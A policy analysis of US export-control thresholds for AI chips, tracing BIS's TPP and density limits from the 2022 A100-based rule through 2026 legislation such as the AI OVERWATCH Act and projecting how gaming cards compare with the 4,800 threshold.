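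In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) worked out which chip features the rules limit, then searched through possible designs that comply and estimated how well each would run a large language model. Compared with a restricted chip, their optimized designs were 4 percent faster at reading a prompt and 27 percent faster at generating text, which depends more on memory bandwidth.

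Ning and Wentzlaff propose adding architectural features to the performance measures. Chips with the same TPP can differ widely in real performance, as the H100 and H200 do when generating text. A good measure would leave little variation among chips with the same score. Their combined measures narrowed the range of performance by a factor of up to 42.4 compared with theoretical computing speed alone. They also argue that architectural features could replace the marketing test, and that a rule could encourage designers to make gaming chips that are inherently weak at AI.

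These results are promising, but they come from design studies of inference, so they do not show that the same criteria would predict training speed. The factor of 42.4 is the best of the results. Manufacturers would also start designing around any new criterion, as *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out. That paper, written before Ning and Wentzlaff published their work, advised BIS to keep the marketing test for the time being because no technical definition then proposed was good enough, but to replace it eventually.

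BIS could exempt CPUs, but CSET points out that Chinese companies could then run models on CPUs and save their scarce AI chips for training. Without an exemption, Intel could disable the matrix circuits in CPUs for China, and some customers might switch to Chinese designs.

### Is there a good reason to catch them anyway?

BIS could defend this breadth by arguing that buyers can pool mid-range cards, that nobody can reliably check how buyers use them, and that exceptions keep the burden low.

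IAPS simulated how many gaming cards Chinese buyers could stockpile by 2035. A well-funded effort could pool hundreds of thousands or even millions, enough to train a model like GPT-4 quickly but not to keep up with the most advanced models. IAPS estimated that high-end gaming cards offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar as data-center GPUs, but that data-center GPUs would be about three times as fast at training large models in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035. The stockpile would probably have at most a fifth of the computing power of China's own AI chips.

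So the premise is sound, but it doesn't support the current line between covered and exempt cards. A million exempt workstation cards with a TPP of 4,750 have the same total TPP as 300,000 H100s. If pooling is the worry, those cards matter more than L4s. To address pooling consistently, BIS would have to control far more products, which would burden the gamers and designers it has spared.

Verifying how chips are used inside China is "structurally very difficult," according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Buyers can redirect chips after import or hide behind shell companies, and China's policy of "military-civil fusion" blurs the line between civilian and military users. BIS also cited that policy as a reason for the controls in 2023. The difficulty of verification is the strongest argument for covering mid-range uses, but it applies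 better to loose cards than to a chip in an MRI scanner, because a buyer would have to take the scanner apart to redirect the chip.

But BIS now relies on sellers' assurances about the buyer and the use when it licenses H200s for China. If those assurances are good enough for an H200, an L4 probably shouldn't need the same ones.

Technology might make checking easier. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require security mechanisms, possibly including location checks, in chips under 3A090 and products under 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A location check could show that a card had left Shanghai, but not what it was calculating. If the final law applied to every 3A090 chip, top gaming cards and L4s would need the mechanisms too.

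The exceptions help a studio or a university that can wait 25 days, but not a shop that sells gaming cards or anyone who needs an L4. The presumption of approval makes refusal less likely for most buyers outside group D:5, but the seller still has to apply for a license if no exception covers the sale.

No one seems to have measured the total burden. In the 2023 rule, BIS estimated 29.4 minutes to complete an application, 3 minutes for an electronic customs filing and less than a minute for keeping records. Those figures leave out lost sales, the effects of delays and the work of classifying products, which one commenter said could involve tens of millions of items. CSET reports that China supplied 27 percent of Intel's revenue in 2023, but that includes all of Intel's products, most of which the controls don't cover. In March 2025, SIA was still asking the Commerce Department to study the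 collateral effects of its chip controls. Separate figures for hospitals, design firms, universities and robot makers are even harder to find, so it isn't possible to say how much the over-inclusion costs them.

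## Where did the threshold numbers come from?

The United States limited computer exports by speed long before AI chips existed. In the 1990s the government paid for a study of how to choose such a limit, and its method is still a good way to test the chip thresholds.

### A floor and a ceiling

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries. The spread of personal computers made that impractical, so officials concentrated on the fastest machines. From 1991 they measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like total processing performance (TPP), this measure gave more weight to operations on longer numbers, but the difference was smaller. A 32-bit operation counted for two-thirds as much as a 64-bit one, compared with half in TPP.

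In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned Stanford University to work out where the limit should be. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, derived two numbers from three conditions for any such control: there must be important national-security problems that need fast computers, hostile countries must be able to work on those problems, and the computers must be practical to control.

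The lower bound is the highest performance that governments can no longer keep from spreading. It depends on how many machines manufacturers sell and through how many channels, how small the machines are, and how easily a buyer can upgrade them. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a product's market matures within two years of its launch. They put the lower bound for mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. A threshold below that would burden U.S. companies without keeping the machines from anyone.

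The upper bound is the lowest performance above the lower bound that an important military use requires. A higher limit would remove controls on computers capable of that use. Goodman and colleagues found a group of weapons research uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS. A second group, at about 10,000 MTOPS, included battlefield surveillance and defense against anti-ship missiles.

A government can justify any threshold between the two bounds, and a cautious one would set it near the lower one. But if ordinary computers become powerful enough for every important military use, no threshold can be justified. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by 1997 and pass 16,000 before 2000, which would put it above the requirements of both groups of uses within five years. They recommended recalculating the bounds at least once a year.

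### How the limit rose in 1996

In January 1996 the government raised its general limit from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS and set higher ones for many buyers:

| Destination | License needed above |
|---|---|
| Tier 1: mainly Western Europe and Japan | No limit |
| Tier 2: much of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | 10,000 MTOPS |
| Tier 3, including China and Russia: civilian buyers | 7,000 MTOPS |
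| Tier 3: buyers of military or weapons-proliferation concern | 2,000 MTOPS |
| Tier 4: countries the U.S. lists as supporting terrorism | Exports essentially banned |

The 7,000 and 10,000 limits match the two groups of military uses in the Stanford study. The 2,000 limit is well below the study's lower bound, and officials could not explain it to the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

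GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) also criticized the study itself, because Goodman and colleagues had no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable and their criteria were vague. They wrote, for example, that a product becomes hard to track somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. They also looked only at American military uses, because the government had too little data on what other countries did with fast computers. GAO's own inquiries suggested that countries such as China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions.

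GAO's finding weakens the case for the lower bound but doesn't settle the matter, because resellers could still divert American machines. The disagreement mattered in practice because the Department of Energy concluded in 1998 that India and Pakistan could now make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS in their nuclear weapons programs. The government had given up a useful restriction on those machines unless the Stanford bound was right and they were already beyond control.

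The number of computer export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Congress then partly reversed the change by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The government had ten days to object, a procedure much like today's License Exception NAC.

*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), a follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, kept the same three conditions. The government raised its limits again in July 1999. In a second report titled *Export Controls*, GAO could not judge whether the new figures were justified, because officials had never clearly defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". Also in 1999, Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop computer as fast enough to fall under export controls, in a film that showed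 tanks surrounding it.

### Why adjusted peak performance replaced MTOPS

By the early 2000s, MTOPS no longer ranked computers correctly. It overstated the performance of systems built from many ordinary processors relative to vector supercomputers, whose processors apply each instruction to a long row of numbers. The calculation sometimes required confidential design details, and even with those, experts could disagree about the result.

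The United States and Japan proposed adjusted peak performance (APP) instead. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, adopted it in December 2005, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) put it into U.S. rules the following April. The formula, which entry 4A003 still uses, multiplies each processor's peak 64-bit speed by a weight (0.9 for vector processors, 0.3 for others) and adds up the results.

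The weights reflect how much of their theoretical peak the two kinds of processor had achieved in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) works through several machines, including these:

| Machine | Peak 64-bit TFLOPS | Weight | APP (weighted TFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray X1E, 1,024 vector processors | 18.4 | 0.9 | 16.6 |
| Cray XT3, 4,096 ordinary processors | 21.3 | 0.3 | 6.4 |
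| Four-processor servers on an Ethernet network | 0.02 per server | 0.3 | 0.006, however many servers |

The XT3 has the higher peak, but the X1E has more than twice the APP. The last row shows that the new measure no longer covered clusters. Buyers could already build a fast system from cheap servers and a standard network, but APP counted only one of those servers. This made sense if such clusters could not be controlled anyway.

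APP was also no use for AI chips, because it excludes arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits. A chip that only does 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it is.

### October 2022: a limit drawn around the A100

BIS therefore wrote a new measure for its first AI chip controls. A chip was covered only if it both scored at least 4,800, calculated much as TPP is now, and could transfer at least 600 gigabytes of data per second to and from other chips, not counting ordinary working memory.

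| Chip | TPP | Speed of links to other chips (GB/s) | Covered in October 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 2,000 | 300 | No |
| **The limit** | **4,800** | **600** | |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 SXM (2022) | 15,832 | 900 | Yes |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (2022) | about 5,285 | 64 | No |

The government set the limits around the A100, which exceeds the first by 4 percent and matches the second exactly. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia an "is-informed" letter about the A100 and H100. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the letter also covered any future chip whose peak performance and chip-to-chip speed were both at least roughly equal to the A100's. The rule published six weeks later used the same two measures.

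BIS didn't confirm the connection. In *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule* (Kendler, 2022), Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary responsible for the rule, declined to comment on the letters and said the rule applied only to "the most advanced chips and supercomputers that exist today". Asked how BIS had defined AI, she answered that the controls were based on the chip's technical parameters, not on a definition of AI. In the rule, BIS explains at length why the government worried about Chinese military computing, from nuclear weapons design to radar jamming, but does not connect any of these uses to a score of 4,800.

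So BIS seems to have started with a product and chosen numbers to fit it. Among Nvidia's main data-center chips, there was a wide gap between the V100 and the A100, so a threshold just below the A100 disrupted little existing trade. The link-speed condition also excluded gaming cards, which is why BIS didn't need a separate data-center test in 2022. The RTX 4090, which went on sale five days after BIS released the rule, exceeds 4,800 but connects to other chips only through an ordinary computer slot.

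The close match, however, depends on how one reads a technical note in the 2022 text, which set an operation's bit length by its longest input "or output". The A100 often multiplies 16-bit numbers and gives a 32-bit result, so its score would have been 9,984 on a literal reading. Kendler's summary of the limit as 300 TOPS at 16 bits suggests that BIS intended the lower figure. The 2023 rewrite removed the ambiguity by counting only the inputs.

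### October 2023: why BIS dropped link speed and added density

The 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid control by failing either one, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800. A year later, BIS wrote that it had learned of further chips with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It did not name them, but the A800 and H800 fit the description. BIS gave no separate reason for deleting the link-speed condition, but the deletion meant that a chip could no longer avoid control by having slower links.

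The deletion left TPP as the only measure, which buyers could evade in a different way. A chip with a quarter of an H100's performance and area would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could purchase four times as many. BIS therefore added performance density to prevent the workaround of "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". The smaller chip would have the same density as the H100, so it would still fall in the higher class, 3A090.a.

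Density also indicates the cost of pooling chips. To match one H100, a buyer needs about 2,700 square millimeters of silicon at a density of 5.92, but about 9,900 at a density of 1.6. More silicon costs more to make and usually uses more electricity. That would explain why BIS allows a higher TPP in low-density chips, although BIS doesn't make this argument.

In the redesign, BIS stopped measuring the links between chips, even though it had become more worried about buyers joining many chips together. The change is easier to defend if engineers can largely make up for slow links with better software. DeepSeek's later work on H800s suggests they can, at least when link bandwidth is cut by about half.

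### What BIS says about 1,600, 2,400 and 5.92

BIS says the higher class covers the most powerful data-center chips, and the lower class covers weaker ones that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. BIS mainly wanted to monitor sales of the lower class rather than stop them. It expected about 3,000 notices a year under the new license exception, compared with about 200 additional license applications.

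The rule lists the thresholds of 1,600, 2,400 and 5.92, and the density limits of 1.6 and 3.2, without giving a calculation, a test result or a military use that requires them.

The two lower TPP limits are a half and a third of 4,800, and 3.2 is twice 1.6. The least round number, 5.92, is 2 percent below the A100's density of 6.04, which suggests that the A100 was again the reference. If Nvidia cut an A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and remain in the higher class. If it cut the A100 into four, each would have a TPP of 1,248, below the lowest TPP limit. This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic, and BIS may have had other reasons.

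One commenter asked BIS to publish the policy justifications for its existing chip and computer controls, or at least to show them to its technical advisory committees. BIS replied that it tries to share such background with the committees, particularly in closed sessions. A fuller explanation may therefore exist that the public cannot see.

### Does the 4,800 line pass the two-bound test?

**The lower bound.** Nvidia launched the RTX 4090, a card small enough to carry in a suitcase, in October 2022 and sold it through ordinary shops in much of the world. By the Stanford study's two-year rule, its TPP of about 5,285 became uncontrollable in October 2024, so the lower bound for gaming cards is already above 4,800. The RTX 5090, with a TPP of 6,704, reaches the two-year mark in January 2027. Treating data-center chips separately helps only in part, because distinguishing them from consumer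 chips is to some extent intractable, as CNAS (2024) told BIS.

The two-year rule gives an implausible result for data-center chips. The H100 is four years old and Nvidia has sold far more than several thousand, so by that rule its TPP of 15,832 should be uncontrollable too. But Chinese companies have ordered millions of slower cards that they believe comply with the export rules, which they would hardly do if they could easily get as many H100s. GAO's criticism that the study's criteria were vague still applies.

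The military uses from the 1995 study no longer help set the upper bound for the threshold. Ten thousand MTOPS is roughly 10 billion 64-bit operations per second, which is less than an ordinary laptop can do. In 2023, BIS named newer uses, including automatic target recognition, guidance for hypersonic weapons, and training frontier AI models.

None of these clearly begins at a TPP of 4,800. A computer that steers a drone has to be small, and the exempt Jetson T5000 has a TPP of 4,140. Developers train large models on thousands of chips, so they can make up for slower chips by using more of them. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its leading language model of 2020, on V100s, each with a TPP of only 2,000. Training Meta's largest Llama 3 model in 90 days would take about 40,700 chips with a TPP of 4,800 or 41,200 with a TPP of 4,750, assuming they ran at 40 percent of peak speed and slow links caused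 no further loss.

The 4,800 threshold therefore fails the test as a limit on a single chip, because shops have sold chips above it for years and no known military use starts just above it.

But the test assumes that one computer can do the whole job, as was often true in 1995. Goodman and colleagues already warned that networked systems did not fit a single measure. Today it makes more sense to apply the two bounds to total computing power, because smuggling a hundred RTX 4090s is easy but gathering and running 40,000 of them unnoticed is much harder. IAPS estimates that Chinese buyers could stockpile enough gaming cards to train a model like GPT-4, but not enough to keep up with the frontier. If so, there is still room between the two bounds. BIS cannot classify total computing power when a distributor sells one card, so the 4,800 threshold limits that total indirectly at best.

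BIS's stated aim also differs from that of the Stanford test. Goodman and colleagues asked which military uses a limit could prevent, whereas Kendler, following the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible". On that view, a threshold is useful if it makes AI development in China slower and more expensive, even if it prevents no particular use.

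The 4,800 line does have that effect. For 16-bit training, a developer limited to chips at 4,750 needs about 8.4 times as many as one using Nvidia's B300, not counting any loss from slower links. But the same reasoning would support many other numbers. A limit of 8,000 would require about five times as many chips, and a limit of 3,000 more than 13 times as many. BIS has not said publicly how large a handicap it wants to impose.

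## How are the thresholds revised, and should they rise as chips improve?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change a chip threshold within days. Most U.S. agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite comments, and then wait before a new rule takes effect, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from these requirements. BIS usually asks for comments once an interim final rule is in force. In January 2026, however, it issued its new review policy for China as a final rule and invited no comments. Because of the exemption, it also did not have to analyze the rule's effect on small businesses. The November 2026 rule became public on 16 November, three days before it took effect, according to Morrison Foerster.

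### Who has a say?

The act tells the Secretary of Commerce to consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. These departments also review license applications, and disagreements go to the Operating Committee for Export Policy. Its chair, a Commerce official, decides, but another department can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the president. The White House budget office reviews rules that count as "significant", such as the January 2026 rule.

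BIS's technical advisory committees are made up of specialists from industry and government, many of whom work for companies that the thresholds affect. The committees helped rewrite the TPP formula in 2023, but they only advise. Their closed sessions let companies discuss unreleased products, so outsiders can't tell how much the committees influence a particular threshold.

The November rule makes it easier to add countries than to change a performance limit. It lets the Secretary of Commerce designate more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

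### The instruments compared

| Instrument | When it can bind exporters | What the public sees | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim final rule | On publication | Full text, with comments afterward | A new rule |
| Final rule | On publication | Full text, often without comments | A new rule |
| Correction | On publication | Full text | A new rule |
| Is-informed letter | On receipt | Nothing, unless someone discloses it | A new letter |
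| Guidance | It explains or suspends existing rules, from the day BIS posts it | Full text | New guidance |
| Act of Congress | After months or years | Drafts, hearings and votes | Another act |

Letters are the fastest way to set a threshold but the least open, and the memory limits in the April 2025 letters are still known only second-hand. An act of Congress is the most open way, because anyone can read the draft, but also the slowest, because only Congress can correct a badly set threshold.

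Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* describes a rule that BIS released in March 2024 to update, correct and clarify its October 2023 rules. The March rule also created License Exception Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA).

### What has changed since 2023?

| Date | Instrument | Main change | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Nov 2023 | Interim final rule | New TPP and density limits, more countries, headquarters rule, wider supercomputer rule | Coverage, review policy, destinations, end uses |
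| 4 Apr 2024 | Correcting rule | Exception for gaming and workstation cards split in two | None of the four; license exceptions only |
| 2 Dec 2024 | Interim final rule | High-bandwidth memory added as 3A090.c | Coverage |
| 15 Jan 2025 | Interim final rule | AI Diffusion Rule | Destinations and review policy, on paper |
| 16 Jan 2025 | Interim final rule | Foundries must presume that advanced chips are controlled | Coverage, by presumption |
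| 14 Feb 2025 | Correction | Text of 3A090 repaired | None |
| Apr 2025 | Letters | Memory and link limits for the companies that received them | Coverage, for recipients |
| 13 May 2025 | Announcement | AI Diffusion Rule not enforced | Destinations, in practice |
| 15 Jan 2026 | Final rule | Case-by-case review for the H200 and slower chips | Review policy |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance | Headquarters rule confirmed | None |
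| 19 Nov 2026 | Interim final rule | Five more countries, remote-computing limit, fewer ways to rebut the foundry presumption | Destinations, end uses, coverage by presumption |

Exporters had little time to absorb some of these changes. BIS issued one interim final rule in December 2024 and two more in January 2025, as the Biden administration was ending (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). The December rule took effect on 2 December, but BIS delayed compliance for certain items until 31 December (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*).

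The figure of 4,800 appears not to have changed since October 2022. BIS reprinted it in February 2025, a Senate bill copied it in April 2026, and BIS announces no new figure in its summary of the November rule. The same figure began to cover gaming cards in 2023, when BIS dropped the link-speed condition. Since then, BIS has kept the published processor limits while changing almost everything around them.

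### The AI Diffusion Rule

The largest of these revisions never took practical effect. In January 2025 BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which required a license to send chips in the higher class almost anywhere in the world. It left the performance limits alone and divided countries into three groups:

- **Eighteen close partners**, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive chips without a limit on quantity if the buyer's parent company was also based in a partner country or the United States.
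- **Countries under a U.S. arms embargo, and Macau**, still faced a presumption of denial.
- **All other countries**, including India, Israel and Poland, could each receive an aggregate TPP of 790 million from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

In the last group, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without drawing on its country's allocation. Large cloud companies could apply for a status that let them exceed the country caps, but they had to keep most of their computing power in the United States and partner countries.

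The rule also controlled the weights of AI models for the first time. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if their weights were unpublished, but BIS exempted those less powerful than the best model with published weights. Unlike any chip threshold, the exemption's cutoff would have risen automatically as open models improved.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, after protests from industry and foreign governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

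The formal rescission came 18 months after the announcement. In the meantime, exporters had to rely on that announcement, which BIS could have withdrawn. The November 2026 rule removed most of the framework, including the control on model weights. Apart from its limit on remote computing, the rule has a much narrower geographic reach than the framework did.

### Bills that would put thresholds into law

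In 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*, the bill's thresholds included a TPP of 2,400, a density of 3.2 and a memory bandwidth of 1.4 terabytes per second. The bill would have banned exports of any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress dropped it from that year's defense bill.

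The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) is more detailed. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in April with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren. The April text creates two classes of data-center chip:

| Class | A chip belongs to it if it meets any of these | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | TPP of 4,800; TPP of 2,400 with density of 1.6; TPP of 1,600 with density of 3.2; memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s; link bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s; the two bandwidths together at 1,700 GB/s | License, with 30 days' notice to Congress |
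| Restricted | TPP of 21,000; TPP of 1,600 with density of 21; or first marketed after 1 January 2026 and above any of the TPP or density limits for covered chips | License always denied |

The bandwidth figures match those Intel reportedly gave its Chinese customers in April 2025, which makes the press report about the letters more credible. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and a density of 19.4, falls just outside the restricted class, while the B200 and B300 fall within it.

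Because of the launch date in the last row, BIS could license an L4, which dates from 2023, but would have to refuse a license for an identical card launched in 2027. The clause would stop Nvidia from designing new data-center chips for China unless they stayed below all the TPP and density limits. It would also push Chinese buyers toward older American designs, which are often less energy-efficient.

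The bill exempts CPUs, so server processors would not become controlled as their performance grows past the limits. It also exempts every chip that is not for data centers, with no upper limit on TPP. The bill would therefore not cover the RTX 5090, but BIS's own rule still would.

Changing the thresholds would become much harder. BIS could not change them until 24 months after the Secretary of Commerce had sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. It would then have to consult Congress, update the strategy and win a majority vote in the Operating Committee, where other departments could outvote it. The April text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the wait could be much longer than two years. BIS would also have to refuse every license for a covered chip until 14 days after Congress received the strategy.

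Congress has slowed changes to a computer export threshold before. A 1997 law made the president wait 180 days after reporting to Congress before raising the threshold for computers exported to countries such as China. In 2000, Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Brian Mast proposed in June, uses the same figures and would let Congress block a license by joint resolution within 30 days. Congress would rarely stop a sale that the president wanted, because a joint resolution needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

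By July, the Senate's defense bill included the AI OVERWATCH Act (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott approved adding it to the final package, along with the Chip Security Act and a bill on chipmaking equipment. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his approval was the last one needed. The Chip Security Act would require Commerce to make companies track where exported AI chips are or monitor their inventories.

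All three are in the final House text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The text came out on 8 December, and Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) expected a House vote as early as that week. The bill was not yet law when that article was written.

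Negotiators seem to have changed the act since April. Press reports describe a ban on Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, whereas the April text had no end date for restricted chips. The performance figures may have changed too. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips. BIS already requires licenses for large volumes of such access, but a later administration could not simply withdraw a requirement set by statute.

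### What a higher limit would change

The 4,800 figure matters mainly for workstation and gaming cards, since the density limits already cover nearly all modern data-center chips. If BIS raised only that figure, to 20,000, the H100 would still be in the higher class because of its density. BIS could therefore relax the controls on gaming cards without relaxing them on the H100.

The case for leaving the threshold at 4,800 TPP rests on the purpose of the controls. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, rejected the older "sliding scale", under which the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. A fixed threshold fits that decision because, as chips improve, it holds buyers further behind the best ones without any new rule. The H100 had 3.3 times the TPP of a chip at the threshold, and the B300 has 12.5 times as much.

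The case against is that ordinary products improve too. How soon that becomes a problem depends on how fast gaming cards gain TPP.

### A projection for 2028

This projection assumes that Nvidia replaces all seven desktop cards in its RTX 50 series by the end of 2028, and that each replacement has 50 percent more TPP. It excludes the versions Nvidia makes for China.

| Card | TPP now | Successor's TPP |
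|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 10,056 |
| RTX 5080 | 3,602 | 5,403 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 2,812 | 4,218 |
| RTX 5070 | 1,976 | 2,964 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 1,518 | 2,277 |
| RTX 5060 | 1,228 | 1,842 |
| RTX 5050 | 842 | 1,263 |

Each kind of limit needs its own assumption:

| Kind of limit | Assumption | Limit in 2028 | Successors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No change | 4,800 | 2 of 7 |
| Scheduled | Rises in step with the foundry transistor limit | 5,600 | 1 of 7 |
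| Tied to the best chip on sale | Same share of the B300's TPP as 4,800 was of the H100's | about 18,200 | None |
| Tied to China's own chips | Equal to Huawei's Ascend 960, as announced for late 2027 | 16,000 | None |

The limit of 4,800 now covers one card in the series. If it stays fixed, it would cover one more in the next generation, and only if performance improves faster than it did last time. The RTX 5080's successor would need a gain of 33 percent to reach 4,800, and the RTX 5070 Ti's would need 71 percent. Last time, the RTX 5090 gained 27 percent over the RTX 4090, and the RTX 5080 gained 15 percent over the RTX 4080.

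The main uncertainty is the treatment of 4-bit numbers. If Nvidia gave its gaming cards the extra 4-bit speed it gave the B300, their TPP would rise by another half and three of the seven would reach the fixed limit, even if they ran games no faster.

### Scheduled increases

BIS's foundry rules already schedule increases in the transistor limit for 2027 and 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. The scheduled limit in the projection raises the 4,800 threshold by the same proportion as the first increase, from 30 billion to 35 billion transistors, and assumes that the new level lasts through 2028.

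A schedule helps chipmakers, who choose a chip's size and speed years before it goes on sale. But BIS has to guess the rate of progress, and a wrong guess can have serious consequences. If a TPP limit of 4,800 in October 2022 had risen at the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs, it would be about 36,000 today, more than twice the H200's TPP.

Manufacturers would also use any extra room under a higher threshold. If Nvidia made three million RTX Pro 5500s in 2027, the most Reuters' source thought possible, and designed them to sit just under 5,600 TPP instead of just under 4,800, the cards would together have about 2.4 billion more TPP, as much as 150,000 H100s.

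### A limit tied to the best chip

A limit set as a share of the best chip's TPP would keep the American lead constant, which is roughly what the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected did. The limit would also depend on Nvidia's decisions. If, since 2022, BIS had scaled all its TPP and density limits to the best chip, the H100 would have been in the higher class while the B200 was the best chip. The launch of the B300 would have moved the H100 to the lower class, which exporters can send to China after 25 days' notice. The B300 is faster than the B200 at 4 bits but not at 8, so the controls on the H100 would have been relaxed because of an improvement in 4-bit arithmetic, for which the H100 has no hardware.

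### A limit tied to China's own chips

This option is the best reasoned. A control achieves little if buyers can get an equivalent product at home, and it may help manufacturers in the buyer's country by removing their competition. The supercomputer rule already includes a version of this idea, since BIS reviews an application case by case if a foreign-made item performs the same function and doesn't need a license under that rule.

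Measuring what China has is difficult. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,500, well over twice the 4,800 limit. But Huawei could not lawfully buy the TSMC-made dies in that chip, so a limit based on the 910C would have risen because the controls had been evaded. Announced speeds also don't show how many working chips a factory can make, and large Chinese orders for Nvidia cards suggest that Huawei can't supply enough.

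An amendment that a member of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) proposed in June would have the government collect better evidence on the speed, memory, links, manufacturing cost and assumed yields of chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer. The April text of the AI OVERWATCH Act also calls for production figures, and for a judgment on whether China would reduce its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips. Selling more could preserve China's dependence on the United States if it would cut back, but would only add to its computing power if it would not. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 suggest that China would keep making its own chips regardless.

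### Should BIS raise the limit now?

The projection is only a weak argument for raising the limit for gamers' sake. The current limit would affect one or two expensive cards, and Nvidia has sold slightly slower versions of such cards in China before. A higher limit would also apply to workstation cards, which Chinese internet companies are trying to buy by the million.

The case for exempting CPUs and robot computers is stronger than for graphics cards, because their makers add AI circuits for ordinary uses and can't easily leave them out. BIS could exempt those products by type, as the Senate bill does for CPUs, and keep the 4,800 threshold for graphics cards. Some companies would then run AI models on exempt CPUs, but slowly.

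The answer could change if a mid-range card, such as the successor to the RTX 5070 Ti, reached the limit, because far more people buy those cards. BIS has not published a recalculation of the 4,800 threshold in the four years since it chose that number, although Goodman and colleagues had advised recalculating computer thresholds every year. The April text of the AI OVERWATCH Act would still let BIS recalculate the threshold for gaming and workstation cards, because the Act would lock only its own definitions.
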